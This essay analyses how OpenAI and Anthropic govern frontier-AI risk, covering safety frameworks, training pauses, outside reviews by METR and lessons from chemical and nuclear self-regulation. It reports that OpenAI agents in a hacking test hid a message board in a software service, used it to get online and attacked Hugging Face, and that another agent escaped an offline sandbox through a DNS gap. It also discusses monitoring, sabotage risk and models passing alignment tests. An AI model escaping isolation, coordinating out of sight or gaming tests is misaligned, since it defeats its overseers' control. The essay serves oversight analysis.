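None of the four teams had "ethics" in its name. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, the January 2026 case study of OpenAI, suggests this was typical. Melissa Wilfley, Mengting Ai and Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo collected 424 articles from the company's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They counted words connected with 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases, and read the passages that mentioned ethics. They also reviewed 180 research publications.

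Only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8 percent, contained "ethics" or a related word. One of the articles with the most uses was a 2024 announcement about a new compliance officer, where the word appeared only in his previous job title at Uber. Of 52 articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used the word in the text. Such words were more common in the research publications, where 17.2 percent contained them, and two of the three publications that used them most had outside co-authors.

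The researchers contrast seven mentions of ethics in 2024 with 687 of safety and 386 of risk. But they may have counted articles for ethics and individual mentions for safety. Their yearly figures for ethics add up to 16, the same as the number of articles that mention it, although they report that five of those articles used the word more than once. Correcting this would make little difference to the comparison, since the 16 articles contain at most 26 mentions.

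The conclusion that the results "identified significant ethics washing" doesn't follow from the counts. OpenAI could study discrimination thoroughly and call it safety work, or write about ethics every day and ignore it in practice. Counts can also mislead when a word has more than one meaning. In the study, "policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly in its technical sense of the rule a trained system uses to choose its next action. The researchers also didn't compare OpenAI with any other company, and they recommend further work on whether public statements match what companies do.

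Still, how a company describes its problem probably influences whom it listens to. If it describes the problem as safety, it will tend to hire people who test models and may see less need for people who ask who should benefit from those models.

### The board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had the formal authority to overrule any of the decisions about these teams. The company began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. Investors had no power to replace the directors. On 17 November that year, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

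Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return and threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. On 22 November Altman returned as chief executive with a mostly new board.

The directors hadn't explained their reasons well enough for the staff to support them. Employees also had a financial interest in Altman's return because they were about to sell some of their shares at a high price. A board that depends on the company's staff can't easily use its powers in a way that most of them oppose, even when the board is right.

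In September 2024 OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a product launch, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. This power may be easier to use, because employees are less likely to resign over a postponed launch.

### How the Preparedness Framework works

The committee also oversees OpenAI's safety framework, the company's policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and a second in April 2025. The second covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose them because they could contribute to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

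OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each category of risk. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open a new route. The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

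OpenAI runs the tests, and its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI wrote the standard, measures its own models against it, and decides what "sufficiently" means. It also chooses which risks to track, and in 2025 it dropped persuasion from the list, saying it would deal with that risk through its rules for users and for model behaviour.

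Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to return to a related subject. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets requirements in California and the European Union and covers "harmful manipulation". But the framework applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed to outsiders, and only in some cases to models it uses internally. The company's own policy also covers earlier stages of development, where its most serious incidents of 2026 happened.

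### The clause about less careful rivals

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this and judge that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) linked the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

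The reasoning resembles the replacement effect in Dewatripont and Tirole's work. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's equally capable model stopped 20 percent, criminals whom OpenAI turned away could use the rival's model. Strict safeguards at OpenAI might then annoy legitimate customers, such as biologists, without preventing many attacks.

The conditions are useful safeguards. Two companies with the same clause couldn't keep lowering their standards in response to each other indefinitely, because each would have to stay more protective than the rival it was responding to. A public announcement would also let critics challenge the decision.

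However, the least careful company would still determine the minimum standard. In the example, OpenAI could reduce its blocking rate from 95 to 21 percent and remain "more protective", so the only serious limit is its own judgment about the overall risk. Even an honest judgment can lead to a bad result. If five companies relax their safeguards and each adds 2 percent to the number of successful attacks, each can call its contribution negligible, but together they add 10 percent. A second dangerous model also gives criminals an alternative if the first company repairs its safeguards.

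### Astra and the first pause

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. It had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach that threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence and the attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents as reasons for new safeguards.

That attack happened in July, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they set up their message board in a service for storing software components and used the same service to get online. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations, so the public did not have to rely only on OpenAI's account.

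OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and postponed its largest planned training run. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the company's first pause of any AI development for safety reasons, and the framework had committed it to stopping at the Critical threshold. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, judging that the model, with suitable tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

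This is good evidence that a company-set threshold can affect behaviour, because OpenAI could have interpreted ambiguous tests in its own favour but accepted a rating that was against its interests. The same events also showed how old the rules were. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

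### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September an agent was practising searches in what was supposed to be a stored, offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send a question to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI didn't stop the run for about another two and a half hours.

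OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its "safety case" had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second, though true, was not enough, because detecting a breach does little good if the model keeps running for hours.

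Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, once OpenAI had added two independent layers of blocking, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them, but it also disclosed an embarrassing failure within a week and gave up valuable training time. A company interested only in its reputation would probably have fixed the gap quietly.

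### Safety cases and staged reviews

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Older safety-critical industries have used such arguments for decades. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI can gain new abilities unexpectedly as it improves, which makes such arguments harder to get right than in aviation or nuclear power.

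A safety case forces a company to write down its assumptions, though they may still be false. OpenAI could tell which part of its September argument had failed because it had written that part down. An outside reviewer might have found the gap earlier by asking how OpenAI knew that the model could not get online.

In November OpenAI described its wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The system divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Reviewers have to assess both the model and its safeguards.

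During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Models at this stage haven't completed their safety training, and researchers sometimes run them in huge groups, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI described working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of isolation.

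If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. A central "Control Room" can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the Control Room fails, research models stop producing output. The automatic stop seems more important than the Control Room's speed, because most of the delay in September came before anyone stopped the run, and stopping a model faster does not shorten the time people take to decide.

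The second stage, internal use, is risky because employees use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI can no longer rely on isolation, so it tests the model's behaviour beforehand, partly by replaying records of past programming work, and monitors everything the model does. Before releasing a model to the public, OpenAI runs more safety tests, including tests by outsiders for its most capable models. After release, it looks for misuse across accounts.

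These measures are much more concrete than a promise to spread safety work across the company. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, although the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. But the November plan left the main decisions inside OpenAI, whose leaders can reject the group's advice and also want to release the next model.

### David Robinson's resignation

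David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and then published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay.

Robinson argued that OpenAI had succeeded through trial and error, which it calls "iterative deployment", and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. As an example, he cited the September incident, in which an alarm sounded but did not shut the model down.

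He also wrote that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or nuclear reactors from melting down. He wanted AI companies to learn from those industries and, before building much stronger models, to find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He thought OpenAI's staff were too busy rushing from launch to launch to consider major changes, so the pressure for safety would have to come from outside. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

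Learning from failures can be a reasonable approach. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, and OpenAI improved its controls after the July and September incidents. But the approach depends on surviving each failure and learning enough from it to prevent a worse one. In September, less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, a model again got past OpenAI's network restrictions, which supports Robinson's worry that the company was not learning fast enough.

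Some of the November measures address Robinson's specific complaint about the alarm, but not his complaint about the culture, which is harder to test. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information shortly before his essay appeared, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with his resignation. Robinson is only one former employee, and people who stayed may see the company differently.

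He does have support from Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's leadership as he was leaving. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, and in September he joined the board of its controlling foundation and the Safety and Security Committee. He wrote that the rapid acceleration of AI carries a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. The committee can delay a launch, so Christiano has some formal power to act on that belief, though the 2023 crisis suggests he would also need to persuade the staff.

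## Anthropic's self-written risk limits and METR's review of them

Jan Leike and John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published the first version of its own. Anthropic has since withdrawn the policy's central promise. It has also let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publish blunt criticism of how Anthropic judges its own risks.

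### From threshold to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, sets four thresholds for dangerous capabilities and pairs each with the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply once a model reaches it. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it, and one concerns AI that automates research.

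A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's staff test for this capability, including with trials that compare how well people do with and without the model. A model over the threshold gets a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Automatic filters block dangerous conversations, outside hackers earn rewards for finding ways around the filters, and security measures make the model harder to steal. Anthropic first applied the package to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

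Every three to six months, Anthropic's own experts write a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. The company's board hears about the decision afterwards.

The safeguards have had at least one large gap. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous strangers to want a bioweapon, but the number of unfiltered exchanges was large. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded its February verdict. The policy required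 nothing more, because in it Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with its reports or to "track and report" noteworthy deviations.

### When is research automated?

The threshold for automated research is the hardest to test. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one, so if the computing power and algorithms behind a model normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold.

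In July 2026 Anthropic settled a difficult case in a way that makes this threshold harder to cross. Suppose models have been gaining 10 points a year on some scale. If AI tools keep the gain at 10 when it would otherwise have slowed to 5, they have doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic won't count the threshold as crossed. The models would have to gain 20 points a year. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend may well continue.

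This is a reasonable definition of an explosion but a poor early warning of one, since the forces slowing progress could weaken after AI has already taken over half the work. The change took effect on 8 July, a week before the date METR later used to identify the models in the August report. Anthropic attributes the change to issues that had "come up in discussion", and nothing public shows that it had a particular model in mind. But a company that decides whether its models have crossed a threshold, and can redefine it shortly beforehand, will always be suspected of changing it to suit a model.

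### What Anthropic dropped and added

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The rule was still there in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards would keep the risks acceptable.

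| Version | Dropped or loosened | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every three months (now six); tests that the board approved in advance; automatic extra safeguards for models able to copy themselves and survive unaided | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A promise to define the next level's tests by the time models reached the current one | A threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes |
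| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Nothing significant |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to hold back without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors do | Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing significant | Power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted reports for all staff with regular clearance (now at least 200 employees) | A duty to disclose that redactions exist |

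Some of the early changes look like honest corrections. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests, and few people in the field would defend its 2023 guesses about which tests to use. The May 2025 change is harder to see that way, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees could steal one anyway.

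The rewrite of 24 February 2026 changed the policy's purpose. Anthropic (2026) presented it as keeping what had worked and making decisions more transparent. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic admits of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The roadmap's goals are also "not hard commitments," though Anthropic promises to grade its progress on them in public.

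Anthropic justifies giving up the promise with a version of the replacement effect. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that this situation had not yet arisen, but it thought the situation likely enough to act in advance.

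Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most likely situation and the one in which a company is most tempted to cut corners. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals at least starts from a binding requirement, and OpenAI must announce publicly if it relaxes that requirement.

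Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, included the abandoned promise in a list of Anthropic's failures in October 2026. In a long reply recounted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility and listed steps that had cost the company money, including strong biological safeguards and support for a California safety law when such laws were unpopular. His broader strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards for everyone by showing that a leading company can meet them. The strategy could work for safeguards that rivals can copy cheaply. It is much less likely to work for a pause, because rivals have strong reasons not to copy one and Anthropic would no longer be setting the example.

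Anthropic writes in the policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties, rather than the companies themselves, to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Amodei has since proposed legislation for this.

### The Trust and the Societal Impacts team

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give some power over the company to people with no financial stake in it. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, the trustees could choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

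Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees receive regular briefings, can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and must approve the choice of reviewers. The board approves changes to the policy itself, and the trustees only have to be consulted. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report, which gives the trustees a veto. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people the veto is meant to check, makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which presumably include whether a decision depends heavily on that argument and therefore whether the veto applies.

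The policy covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage rules and to research by its Societal Impacts team, a part of the Anthropic Institute that studies how people use Claude. As an ethics research unit, the team has the unusual advantage of being able to analyse real conversations. For *How people use Claude for support, advice and companionship* (June 2025), it started with about 4.5 million conversations and used software to sort and summarise them so that staff didn't have to read them. About 2.9 percent, or 130,000, were emotional or personal, and fewer than 0.5 percent involved companionship or role play. In supportive conversations, Claude pushed back against the user less than 10 percent of the time.

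Strauss and colleagues had found no company papers on relationships with chatbots up to March 2025, so this study began to fill a gap. But it looked at conversations individually instead of following people over months, so it couldn't show whether anyone became dependent on the chatbot. The low figure for companionship is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat the count.

### Three reviews that accepted the conclusion and criticised the argument

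Anthropic began practising outside review of its risk claims in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic published the report with an internal critique and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR had seen an unredacted draft.

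METR's next review was harsher. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because its own tests, and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a field of research, supported it. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

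The most serious claim in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably aren't capable of serious secret sabotage, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably stop most of the harm even if the models were misaligned.

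Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

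It matters a great deal which layer the reassurance comes from. METR put the most trust in the models' limited ability to carry out serious sabotage, and that layer will weaken as Anthropic makes its models more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1 percent chance that such a model could carry out serious sabotage, and a 50 percent chance that monitoring would miss it. The overall risk is then 1 in 2,000 (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005). If a later model has a 50 percent chance of being able to carry out the sabotage and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 40.

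METR's verdict on automated research was similarly mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What METR could see and what it could compel

METR wrote the October review under fairly restrictive terms. It worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed some wording and clarified some points after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. The veto still seems inconsistent with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which lets outside reviewers publish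 anything except confidential information, though Anthropic may not have regarded this as a full review under the policy.

The terms of METR's review improved while METR was finishing it. Amodei had promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had started giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic also gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

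Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information. It cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say where the cuts affected them, so readers know that important evidence is missing and roughly what kind it is. That is a big improvement on the withheld papers at Google, which outsiders learned about only through leaks, but readers still have to rely on METR's interpretation of the missing evidence.

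METR is funded mainly by donations. Its stated practice has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. But METR can't study a company's unreleased models without that company's permission, so it depends on Anthropic for access that it needs almost as much as funding.

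*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it is too close to the people it examines, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who are related to, dating or living with anyone there, but it doesn't bar friends of employees. Gyges thinks the stricter rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from reviewing Anthropic.

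METR has now twice said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, so its published reviews don't seem to be favours to friends. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because METR's reviews could not compel Anthropic to delay a model, repair its monitoring or even reply. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The policy requires an outside review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has itself judged to be over the threshold for automated research.

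### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Anthropic's own staff. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and had co-written the internal critique of the 2025 pilot report. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, *AISN #81*, reported that after Coxon's resignation Hubinger gave a personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade as above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

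Hubinger's two judgments are compatible if most of the danger comes from models that don't exist yet. But in that case, a Risk Report showing that today's models are fairly safe addresses only a small part of Coxon's complaint, which was about the companies' overall behavior.

Anthropic is unusual in employing a senior manager who publicly puts the chance of the AI industry killing everyone above one in ten. The policy gives staff some protection when they speak this openly. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns, while many Google DeepMind employees are still bound by a non-disparagement clause. Anthropic's staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. These measures didn't require the company to change anything when Coxon resigned. His resignation also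 doesn't show how many colleagues agreed with him, and those who did may have stayed because they thought they could do more good inside the company.

### Does invited criticism show that self-regulation works?

Anthropic has a good record of disclosing embarrassing facts. It could have blocked the October review but didn't, and it then gave METR more access and fewer restrictions. A company that wanted only good publicity would have looked for a gentler reviewer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a separate review of the August report, lists alarming disclosures, including one case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring and another in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Outsiders would probably never have discovered these mistakes.

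Publication itself also puts some pressure on Anthropic. Customers, journalists and legislators can now quote METR on the weakness of Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's engineers know that METR will examine it again.

The other reading is that Anthropic has risked little so far. In all three of its 2026 reviews, METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was low, so the company has never had to choose between following a reviewer's verdict and launching a model. The timing also reduces the pressure on Anthropic, because METR published its verdict on the July models in October and November, when any harm they would do inside the company could already have happened.

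Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a problem that a METR veto would not solve. Companies don't yet make structured claims about loss of control that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to pass such tests. If METR and Anthropic disagreed about a model next year, each could defend a very different risk estimate, and the current policy would let Anthropic use its own.

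The more generous reading seems right about Anthropic's openness, and the harsher one about its limits. Anthropic could easily narrow the gap. Its policy already mentions finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider a Risk Report, and Anthropic says it "may require this later". If it also had to answer each criticism in writing before releasing its next major model, METR still wouldn't have a veto, but ignoring METR would delay the release.

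## Industry-wide self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and AI

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because careless rivals could keep going while it paused. A standard that every company accepted and followed would deal with that problem. American chemical manufacturers and nuclear utilities both tried this after disasters, and the utilities seem to have been much more successful.

### Responsible Care

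In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched the Responsible Care programme and made it compulsory for members.

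The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, which set out the procedures companies should have but not how much pollution they should cut. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

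King and Lenox could test the programme because American law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry, then measured how far actual emissions differed from the prediction, in effect comparing a synthetic-fibre plant with other fibre plants of its size.

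Chemical firms that joined the industry's self-regulation program tended to pollute more than similar firms that stayed out, and after joining they improved more slowly. Toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so a member could truthfully report large cuts even though non-members were improving faster. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it can't settle whether membership affected improvement.

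It is also possible that members improved slowly because they had harder problems to begin with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to rule this out with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. In an earlier version of the paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does nothing directly to Dow's plant in Louisiana. (The method would fail if Dow copied the cleaner process from one plant to the other.)

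The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year on average, so the gap equaled between three and four years of average reductions.

King and Lenox suggest how joining a self-regulation program could make a firm worse. The shared badge works as a "smoke screen" that makes dirty and clean companies look alike, so campaigners and regulators put less pressure on the dirty ones. This is plausible, but emissions data can't show what managers were thinking.

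### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care did better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. A different statistical method put the figure at 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even the lower estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

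An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its workers, while much of the damage from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies therefore had a selfish reason to use what they learned from each other about preventing accidents. They had less reason to spend money on cutting emissions, and the programme gave them no additional reason to do so.

From 2005 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, required its members to get outside certification. The council says that members must renew their certificates every three years, and that independent auditors visit their headquarters and plants to check that they have a system for continually improving performance.

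Many critics had wanted third-party certification, but it made little measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed small improvements. But an auditor who checks for a management system can properly certify a plant with weak targets if it has a good procedure for meeting them.

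### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards and told the industry to also set and enforce its own. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when it considered INPO as a model for oil companies after the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. At that time INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. About 20 people spent five or six weeks on each inspection, including two weeks at the plant. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. Peer evaluators who joined for a single inspection could not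 come from the utility they were inspecting.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each nuclear site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president showed the 26 utility chief executives everyone's grades in a private meeting, and any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it there. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1. The chairman of American Electric Power told a reporter, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2010).

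Bad grades also cost utilities money, because the mutual company that insured their plants saw INPO's grades and charged more for poorly rated sites. No utility had tried to leave INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, backed up INPO's oversight. INPO normally kept its grades from the public, but it told the NRC about serious problems at individual plants. From 1984, INPO inspectors reported dangerous conditions at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response and kept pressing, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a plan for restarting it,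 a panel convened by INPO attacked the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

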